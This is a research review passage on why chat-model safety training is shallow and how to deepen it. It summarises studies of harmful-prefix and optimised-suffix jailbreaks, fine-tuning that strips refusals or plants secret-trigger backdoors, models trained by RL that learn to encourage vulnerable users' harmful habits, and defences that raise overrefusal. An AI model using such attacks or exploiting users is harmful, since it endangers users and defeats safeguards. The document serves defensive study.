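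Neither reason is convincing as stated. A transformer, the kind of network behind these chatbots, passes every token through the same number of layers, so the three-hundredth token isn't at the end of a longer chain than the third, as it would be in an older recurrent network. It also uses the same weights at every position. More fundamentally, pretraining uses the same loss on much longer texts. If models couldn't learn about late tokens from this loss, base models would be bad at predicting them, but Lyu and colleagues found that prediction gets easier further in.

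Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, but the evidence in their main text consists of KL divergences and counts of the tokens to which the base model still gives high probability. Qi and colleagues did measure gradients by position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, and found that both the loss and the gradients were much larger over the first few tokens. This fits both the fading-signal theory and Lyu and colleagues' account, since the chat model gave harmful openings very low probability and their continuations much higher probability. The experiment also trained a safe model to be harmful, which is the reverse of safety training.

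The claim that safety training changes later predictions incompletely, rather than not at all, has better support. Bach and colleagues repeated their four-token test on Llama-3.1-8B, but at each step they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. This exaggerates any difference between the two models. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If safety training had left the later predictions unchanged, there would have been no difference to exaggerate. The penalised tokens were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, so it isn't obvious why penalising them restores safety, but the chat model seems to retain a weak tendency to break off a harmful answer.

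### Where a reply's harm is decided

In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) attributes shallow alignment to the training objective. RLHF scores a finished reply, and Young asks how much of that score depends on each token. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Each new token raises or lowers this expectation, and the changes add up to the harm of the finished reply minus the harm expected at the start.

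To find the gradient at position $t$, Young multiplies these changes by the score function, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, which gives the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more probable. Changes before $t$ drop out because they are already settled when the model chooses the token. Changes after $t$ drop out because they average zero. What remains is a covariance:

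$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\left(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training doesn't favor one token over another. Young calls the last position that can still affect the harm score the "harm horizon". The gradient is exactly zero at every position after it. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for robots, includes a closely related formula in a section on standard identities, so the formula isn't specific to safety.

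Young also defines the harm information of a position as the average squared change in expected harm when the model picks that token, and proves that the gradient there is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information. If the harmful opening and its continuation in the break-in example are each treated as a single step, the opening has 0.194 of harm information before training and the continuation has 0.054. After training reduces harmful openings to one reply in a thousand, the continuation has only 0.00025, about 220 times less than before. This illustrates Qi and colleagues' informal point about RLHF that a model that rarely starts a harmful reply gets little signal for learning to back out of one.

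Young goes further and concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well they are optimised. This follows only if the opening determines the harm score. Young's objective adds expected harm, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the KL divergence from the base model. At the exact optimum, the probability of each complete reply is the base model's probability multiplied by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$ and then rescaled. In the example, the base model opens harmfully 60% of the time and then continues harmfully 90% of the time. Here, $\lambda = 7$ and harm is either 0 or 1.

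| How the rater scores a harmful opening followed by a refusal | Optimal model opens harmfully | Optimal model continues harmfully after that opening |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.1% | 90% |
| Harmless | 13% | 0.8% |

As Young says, the best model is shallow if the rater penalises a harmful opening regardless of what follows. But if the rater doesn't penalise the opening when the reply goes on to refuse, the best model sometimes starts the burglary guide and almost always abandons it. The KL penalty therefore doesn't always make shallow training optimal, although the second cause on Gu and colleagues' list might suggest that it does. Real training may never reach this second optimum because harmful openings become too rare to learn from, but in that case the obstacle is the optimisation process.

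Young's proof that the KL divergence follows harm information also assumes that $\lambda$ is small and that each position can be adjusted separately. In a real model, a change made for the first token can affect other positions.

The same formula gives a different result for the woman who withdrew from her friends over a month. If a rater would approve every reply the chatbot was likely to give her, expected harm is the same whatever token comes next, and the gradient is zero at every word. Only a score based on the whole month could create a training signal. Young's analysis concerns a single output, so it does not cover how training would divide such a score among dozens of replies and the woman's own messages.

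### Where the explanations make different predictions

Under all these accounts, training on replies that begin harmfully and then refuse should help, so its success can't show which explanation is right. On Qi and colleagues' account, such training would supply the missing examples. On Lyu and colleagues' account, a refusal in the middle of a burglary guide is improbable under the base model and so produces a large gradient. Young derives a similar remedy, penalizing the model whenever it is unlikely to produce a word such as "Sorry" after a harmful passage. Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of such a word. An addition of 5 would raise its probability from 1% to about 60%.

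Moving the decision later in the output is more informative. In *ShallowDefend*, where the model assesses a request first, the effect of training moved with the decision, and overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on what replaced it. Young's account predicts this, because the decision largely settles whether the reply is harmful. The result also fits Lyu and colleagues' account if the base model can't easily predict the decision. It is harder to explain by a signal that simply weakens with distance from the start of the output.

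Researchers could distinguish Young's account from Lyu and colleagues' by looking at words late in a response that are unpredictable but harmless. For example, a refusal to help with a break-in might go on to suggest calling a locksmith or a neighbour. If the base model has no preference and the training examples consistently suggest a locksmith, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should change the model's prediction. Young's formula gives no gradient for that choice, since neither suggestion is harmful. Because ordinary chat models also learn style and helpfulness, researchers would have to compare models trained separately with SFT and with a reward for harmlessness alone.

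DPO is harder to classify, because its loss doesn't determine whether each reply becomes more or less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that such losses specify only how likely the preferred reply should be relative to the rejected one. Doubling the probability of a refusal while halving that of the burglary guide gives the same loss as halving the refusal's probability and cutting the guide's to an eighth. In the second case both replies become less likely, and the loss doesn't determine what the model will write instead.

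The accounts also disagree about what longer training would do. Under Young's assumptions, more of the same training never affects positions beyond the harm horizon. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, late predictions become less protected from change with every update, so enough training could change them. Bach and colleagues expect extra training to help if it targets the late positions directly.

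## Experiments that change a trained model's weights

Makers of companion and support chatbots often fine-tune a model that another developer has already safety-trained, using the kind of conversation they want it to have. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) describes fine-tuning for empathy as standard practice in many applications. According to *PsychēChat* (2026), most safeguards in existing counselling models come from filtering the training dialogues and from safe behaviour the model acquires implicitly. The safety of these chatbots therefore depends heavily on whether the original safety training survives fine-tuning. Any safety lost this way is already gone at the first message, whereas drift develops during a conversation.

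### Harmless data and two models that disagree

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a chat version of Gemma, on three datasets with no harmful content. Samsum pairs chat dialogues with summaries, SQL Create Context is used to train models to write database queries, and GSM8k contains school math problems. The table gives the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI, averaged over three runs.

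| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| GSM8k | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Llama gave harmful answers to about 5 of 330 harmful requests before it was trained to summarise dialogues, and to about 77 afterwards. Gemma's count rose from about 6 to about 7.

Gemma's score on the mathematics problems rose from 28.5 to 63.3, a bigger gain than Llama's, and its summaries also improved considerably, so it didn't avoid the loss of safety by learning less. Its refusals aren't especially hard to remove either, since deliberate fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples raised both models' harmfulness rates above 80%.

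Qi and colleagues suspect that the opening tokens are also responsible for the safety losses from harmless training. When they restricted how far fine-tuning could move the first five tokens, Llama's rate after Samsum was only 3.2%. Summaries begin directly with their content, so Llama may have learned from them to start answering immediately. But that wouldn't explain why Gemma responded differently to the same training, or why mathematics answers, which also begin directly, hardly affected Llama. Two models are too few to tell whether the difference between them comes from their safety training or something else.

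The choice of training examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless examples weakened a model's safeguards when they resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients. Its own experiments train a model to answer harmless requests it had wrongly refused, and examine when it starts answering harmful requests as well. The maker of a support chatbot might have good reason to train a model this way, because an overcautious one could refuse to discuss death with someone in mourning.

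### Newer models, role-play and empathy

The effect also occurs in models other than Llama-2. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found it in a Mistral model after training on mathematics, code and the sentiment of film reviews. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned three models from 2024 on Dolly, a general collection of instructions and answers. All three then scored substantially higher than before on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.30, Qwen2.5-14B 0.20 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.22, so the larger Qwen model was no safer than the smaller one.

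Role-play training is closer to what companies that make companion chatbots do. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compared 95 models before and after fine-tuning each one to play a particular character. Their average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while their average safety score on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 98.46 to 74.78.

Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations, and separately on 1,431 examples from ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations. They then gave each model 300 harmful instructions and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase.

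| Model | Before | After EmpatheticDialogues | After ESConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.0% | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.7% | 88.3% | 44.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 84.7% |

The Llama model had almost no safeguards before this training, so it had little to lose. In the other three models, training on EmpatheticDialogues clearly reduced safety, while training on ESConv had mixed effects, so emotional subject matter can't be the whole cause. Some of the apparent damage may come from the scoring, which could miss a warmly worded refusal. But some failures were real. After training on replies rewritten to be warmer, one model answered a request about torture by listing several methods and adding "I'm here for you every step of the way".

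Cheung and Yang blame the pattern of the conversations rather than their warmth. Users in ordinary empathetic dialogues are seldom hostile or unreasonable, so the dialogues contain few examples of someone being kind but firm. When Cheung and Yang rewrote the users as blunt and sceptical and the replies as warm but calming, all four models became safer on both tests, although the data included no explicit refusals. For Qwen, the gains over ordinary warmth training were not statistically significant. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single requests. The only test of longer conversations used one model and 50 samples, and the difference between 6% and 2% was too small to mean much.

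Warmth training also affects conversations without harmful requests. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies so that they validated the user's feelings and sounded like a trusted friend, while keeping the facts the same. According to Cheung and Yang's summary, models trained on these replies became less accurate, and their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user against the facts or the user's own interest, rose by eleven percentage points. This result matters more than any jailbreak rate for the woman who withdrew from her friends over a month, because a more sycophantic chatbot would presumably have been quicker to agree that she could do without her counsellor.

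### A direction and a few neurons

Safety might be easy to remove because it occupies only a small part of the model. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in their activations. Blocking this direction made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of examples and subtract:

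$$v = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\|\bar h_+ - \bar h_-\|}$$

For a compliance direction, $\bar h_+$ could be the average over harmful requests that a model answered and $\bar h_-$ the average over those it refused. Cheung and Yang used this method to test whether warmth and compliance lie along similar directions, in which case training for one would also push the model towards the other. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 when they are unrelated. Before fine-tuning, the cosine was 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B but below 0.08 in the other three models. After ordinary warmth training it fell in all four models, including those that became easier to jailbreak. It should have risen if the training weakened safeguards by bringing the two directions closer together. Cheung and Yang call this part of their work exploratory, and its results count against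 their explanation at least as much as for it.

Other researchers have looked for the individual neurons, the computing units inside each layer, that safety depends on. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models that had only had supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also been trained for safety with DPO. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the safer version into the less safe one recovered over 90% of the safer version's safety performance. Those neurons made up 5.7% of all neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Randomly chosen sets of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, did significantly worse. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites later studies that estimate the safety-related share at under 1% of all parameters. The figures can't be compared directly because parameters and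 neurons are different units.

If harmless fine-tuning removed safety by overwriting these neurons, freezing them should prevent the loss. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) tested this while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, another general instruction dataset. Freezing worked only with ten training examples and more than half of the neurons frozen. The paper suggests that fine-tuning creates new routes through the model that bypass the frozen neurons. If so, the model could answer harmful requests even with its safety neurons intact.

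Blocking one direction can stop a model from refusing because the decision to refuse passes through that direction. The model may still recognise danger and weigh the context in many other places, and the earlier probe results suggest that much of that recognition comes from pretraining. These findings therefore don't show that safety is a filter attached to an otherwise unsafe model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* concludes that superficial knowledge is a large part of alignment, but that reasoning and the use of context matter as well. Safety training may change outputs without fully changing internal representations, but *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), treats this as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models and interventions. Safety also involves more than refusal, and nobody has shown that a chatbot's readiness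 to ask a withdrawn user about her friends depends on the same direction as its refusal to explain burglary.

### Refusals as memorised strings

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) look for the weakness in the refusals themselves. They sampled 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of each reply. The most common opening appeared in around 1% of replies to harmless instructions and over 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". The researchers hypothesize that such a formula is an outlier in the model's output, easy to learn but poorly connected to everything else the model does, and therefore easy to overwrite.

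In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal and, in a separate run, with one fixed sentence unrelated to the request. In both runs, the model learned the reply almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also gave it to new harmful requests. Learning to refuse in this way looks much like learning to recite an arbitrary sentence. The gradients were also similar in size, at 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the arbitrary sentence, compared with 7.3 for natural replies that explained what was wrong with each request. That comparison used only four requests, and the replies differed in length as well as in naturalness.

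Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues then measured how much safety remained after continued fine-tuning. The table shows harmfulness rates on AdvBench for two of their three combinations of model and safety data.

| Model and safety replies | After safety training | After continued fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, natural replies | 28.8% | 58.7% |
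| Mistral-7B, fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B, natural replies | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Models trained on natural replies ended up safer than those trained on fixed refusals, which supports the idea that the form of a refusal matters. But they did not clearly retain their safety better. In Qwen, the rate rose by about 30 points with natural replies and 26 with fixed refusals, so the advantage there came entirely from a safer start. In Mistral, the rises were about 60 points with natural replies and 63 with fixed refusals. The third combination favours natural replies more, with rises of about 26 and 38 points respectively. Fixed refusals may make safety more fragile, but most of the fragility remained after they were replaced.

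### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour, which they call elasticity, because pretraining used far more data than alignment. Their proof treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits.

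Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the alignment data and $D_3$ a small dataset for further fine-tuning. For each of the first two, $\gamma_i$ measures how badly the model compresses that dataset. The theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, adding new data should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data something like 100,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker one stretches further:

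$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{model}} \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

The size of each dataset plays the part of a spring's stiffness, and the change in KL divergence plays the part of the stretch.

The proof assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, and that the model compresses them as well as possible down to a limited depth. It also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items carry much of the probability. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as their main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice fine-tuning comes last, usually with no pretraining text mixed in, so recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. The theorem also predicts that the fit to the pretraining data gets worse, though much more slowly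 than the fit to the alignment data. Strictly, this means that the model loses its alignment training faster than its pretraining, which is a weaker claim than that it is pulled back towards the base model.

Their experiments are consistent with the idea but don't prove it. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies began safer but deteriorated faster, and the decline later levelled off. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. But training on unsafe replies makes a model less safe whether or not it also tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour. Harmless data would have been a better test, but the theory does little to explain Qi and colleagues' results with such data. Its main variables are dataset sizes, which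 don't explain why training on dialogue summaries should do so much more damage than training on mathematics problems.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cleaning the pretraining text helps, as it should if models fall back on that text. The study used an invented world of drugs and their effects, and very small models with 135 million weights. The researchers removed every passage stating which drug would cause a given harmful effect, but kept passages that listed each drug's side effects. The model learned to refuse harmful questions, yet after harmless fine-tuning it answered 43.2% of them, apparently by working backwards from the side effects. A version that was also trained to label text as safe or unsafe throughout pretraining answered 2.2% of them. Models evidently also fall back on abilities that no single pretraining passage contains.

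### Safety that survives later training

In some experiments safety training lasts. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that use simulated tools to carry out tasks, such as changing a patient's medication dose. The safe course is often to look something up or ask before acting. Plaut expected that training for helpfulness would quickly undo training for safety, and measured the share of the safety gain that remained:

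$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Here $S$ is a model's safety score. Across four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights, persistence was 84%.

Plaut says that this does not contradict the findings on chat models, because the tasks involve a different kind of safety. Most of the requests were legitimate, and refusing could be dangerous, as with a request to send firefighters to a burning building. Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap more in such tasks. The training method may also have helped. Both stages used DPO, and the second stage used the safety-trained model as the frozen reference, so the loss discouraged large departures from safe behaviour, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do. Before Plaut trained them, the models had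 also scored badly on these tasks, even though their developers had already given them safety training. This supports the coverage claim that safety training often fails in situations developers did not train for.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) comes closer to emotional conversation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to please simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse. Half the users were open to changing their behaviour, and half were insecure and easily persuaded. A model could please the insecure users by encouraging a harmful habit, but it could also earn high rewards with safer replies. The researchers measured how much more a model encouraged harmful behaviour in the insecure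 users than in the others.

In the life-coach setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users much less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. The relationship reversed in the two other settings, general advice and political questions, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the model had the role of a therapist and whether it had to infer a user's weakness from the way they wrote. Even in the life-coach setting, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights resisted only at first. It showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of training, but then exploited users more than the two smallest models in its family.

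The restraint seems to come from training each model only on its own replies. A model that rarely encourages drinking produces few such replies for the algorithm to reward. Qi and colleagues blamed the same lack of variety for RLHF's failure to teach recovery from a harmful opening, but here it protects the model's existing safety. Eshuijs and colleagues report that training on replies from other sources bypasses this protection. Most supervised fine-tuning uses such replies, so a company that trains a companion on written dialogues can't rely on the protection. The main comparison also varied model size, not safety training, and larger models differ in many other ways.

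Scores on a jailbreak benchmark barely correlated with exploitation in any of the three settings (−0.09, +0.07 and +0.21). Scores on a sycophancy benchmark correlated much more strongly for general advice, where models rated less sycophantic before training exploited users less afterwards (−0.87), but this pattern did not hold in the life-coach setting (+0.31). These estimates are rough because they come from only 11 models, but they suggest that a developer who checks a customised companion only for refusals could miss a tendency to encourage vulnerable users in harmful habits.

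## Training experiments that try to make safety deeper

If chatbots are fragile because safety training mostly changes the first words of a reply, training that also changes later words should make them more robust. Several groups have tried this, either by retraining finished chat models or by starting during pretraining. Each attempt also tests that explanation, though some of the tests are easy to pass. A model trained to recover from harmful openings should do well when someone supplies one, so resistance to attacks that weren't in its training is stronger evidence.

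### Teaching a model to back out

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each comes from a triplet of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. They cut the harmful reply off after $k$ tokens and put the refusal straight after it. For the break-in request, the result might read "First, check the windows I cannot fulfill your request". These are the recoveries that ordinary training data lack. Training minimised

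$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over examples. The first term makes the refusal more probable after the request and the first $k$ harmful tokens. Qi and colleagues used 256 triplets. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term keeps the model useful. Here $x'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ is the reply the model gave before this training, so the term penalises the model for changing its ordinary answers. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives this second term most of the weight.

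The table shows how often the model answered harmfully before and after the training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
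| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

At the new continuation rate, the million break-in requests in the earlier worked example would produce about 45 harmful replies instead of roughly 570. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8% before the training.

The first two rows mostly confirm that the model learned what it practised, so the others are more informative. An optimised suffix is a string, found by an algorithm through trial and error, that is added to the request to make the model likely to open with something like "Sure, here is". In the sampling attack, someone varies the settings that control how randomly the software picks tokens until a harmful reply appears. Both attacks work by getting the model past the opening of its reply, and both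 became less effective, as the diagnosis predicts. But on HEx-PHI the suffix attack still succeeded half as often as before. Either the suffix also interferes with the model's ability to recover, or these attacks exploit something besides shallowness.

The model trained for deeper safety also lost less safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safeguards, although in several cases the damage was smaller than in the original model. Safety that extends further into a reply is therefore somewhat harder to remove through fine-tuning, but it is far from guaranteed to survive.

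### Guarding the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues' other remedy takes shallowness for granted and protects the part that matters. It changes the loss used in later fine-tuning to

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. This resembles the DPO formula, but it compares the new model with the frozen one separately at each token. The number $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds the model in place at position $t$.

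The gradient shows how it works. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token $\rho$ times as probable as it was in the frozen model. The loss then multiplies the usual push on that token by

$$w = \frac{2}{1+\rho^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start, $\rho = 1$ and $w = 1$, so training is normal. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its training update shrinks to 2% of the usual size if $\beta_t = 2$ and 89% if $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The model can therefore learn new material almost freely after the first five tokens, while the probabilities of those five stay fairly close to their original values.

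They tried this against three kinds of deliberately harmful fine-tuning. One used 100 harmful examples. Another taught the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open every answer with an affirmative phrase. The third taught the model to answer harmful requests only when they contained a secret trigger. The table gives the harmfulness rates after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they were all below 2%.

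| Fine-tuning | Llama, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Secret trigger, when present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

The constraint only slightly reduced performance on harmless tasks. It lowered Llama's score for summarising dialogues from 51.7 to 50.1 and its score on database queries from 99.1 to 98.5. The largest drop was in mathematics, from 41.7 to 37.4, while Gemma did as well with the constraint as without it.

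This is some of the best evidence that safety in these two models depends on the opening, because constraining the first five tokens preserved most of it. But the method does not make safety deeper. The loss lets the model learn the later part of a harmful answer almost normally, so anyone who can supply the opening would presumably still get the rest. The method also works only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to use it. An attacker with the weights would not, but a company turning an open model into a companion could. It may not suit companions, because their warmth shows in their first words, where the constraint limits changes.

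### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues think depth is the wrong target, because their attack works on models whose replies begin safely. The attack inserts a harmful passage partway through a refusal, so they train the model to recover wherever the harmful text appears.

For each triplet, they cut the refusal at 32 random places and insert the first 50 tokens of the harmful reply at each. They then look for the place where the model is most inclined to carry on harmfully, using the score

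$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) - \max_{c}\frac{1}{|c|}\log \pi(c \mid \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the request plus the harmful reply so far, $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next $n$ tokens of the harmful text, and $c$ ranges over four stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot fulfill". A high score means the model is likely to continue the harmful text and unlikely to start refusing. The model is then trained to give the refusal from the highest-scoring position.

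They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each trained further on the same 256 triplets along with harmless requests. The table shows the share of attacks after which the model produced no refusal phrase within 50 tokens.

| What the model practised | 50 harmful tokens at the start | 100 at the start | 50 inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
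| Refusing after a harmful opening | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Refusing after the worst insertion | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The first row is a control for Qi and colleagues' result. Extra training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable to harmful openings, so the improvement in the other rows must come from the harmful text in the examples, not just from more safety training.

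The second row may be unfair to Qi and colleagues' method, because Lyu and colleagues always used an opening of 50 harmful tokens, whereas the original recipe mixed lengths up to 100 and left half the examples without a harmful opening. The fixed length could help explain why protection weakened so much between 50 and 100 tokens. Results on other models were also less one-sided. Gemma-2-9B became much better at recovering from insertions, but it failed 18.1% of the time against 50-token harmful openings, compared with 13.5% for the version trained on openings.

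The new training also cut the success rate of optimised suffixes on 200 standard requests from 34.5% to 2.5%, and three other attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. This comparison was with the original chat model, so extra safety training could account for part of the gain. Lyu and colleagues included harmless requests to keep the model useful but report no score for usefulness, so any loss of usefulness is unknown. They present the method as a first attempt.

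### Deciding before replying

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach. It argues that if a few early tokens decide the rest of the reply, they are a good place to put a proper decision. Before each reply, the model writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause real harm. It then writes COMPLY or REFUSE before answering.

The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on scripted conversations of up to seven turns. Half were attacks that hide a harmful request by spreading it over several messages, and half were harmless. Since the researchers knew which were attacks, they could use a simple rule for the reward. The model scored 1 if it labelled the final turn correctly and then wrote a reply, and 0 otherwise. The rule required a reply because the model could otherwise have earned full marks on the attacks by writing only REFUSE. In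 another version, a harmfulness classifier judged the reply itself, and the model could also choose to redirect the user safely.

The table shows results for the rule-based version on two models with 8 billion weights.

| | Llama-3.1, before | Llama-3.1, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five test sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
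| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

Asking the models to use the same format without the training raised the average only to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen, so most of the gain on Llama and nearly half of it on Qwen came from the training. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but those tests don't use the chat format and would miss many changes in how the model converses. The main drawback appears in the last two rows, XSTest and XSB, which contain harmless requests that look dangerous. Both trained models refused more than half of those in XSB. A support chatbot that did the same could turn away grieving people who mention death.

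The decision line mattered more than the assessment before it. When the researchers trained a version of Llama without the decision line, it still assessed each request, but its safety against human attackers fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less. Training also affected more than the decision line. When the researchers forced the trained Llama model to write COMPLY, its replies stayed almost as safe as when it generated its own decision, whereas the untrained model's safety collapsed.

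Yet the trained models are still shallow in one respect. The researchers forced the decision to be REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful answer. Trained Llama resisted well when the harmful text was short, but weakened as it grew longer. Trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained version, and the difference disappeared with more harmful tokens. Someone who can write into the chatbot's reply can therefore still get around the defence, but someone who controls only their own messages would find it much harder. Concentrating safety in a few tokens isn't necessarily a weakness against ordinary users if the model makes a good decision in those tokens.

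### Adding examples during pretraining

The remedies so far all start from a finished chat model. If the elasticity argument is right and tuned models fall back on what they learned in pretraining, it might be better to build safety in at that stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way pretraining text portrays AI systems affects how a model behaves.

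The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed text about AI and stories of malevolent machines. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI systems choose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any safety training.

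| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
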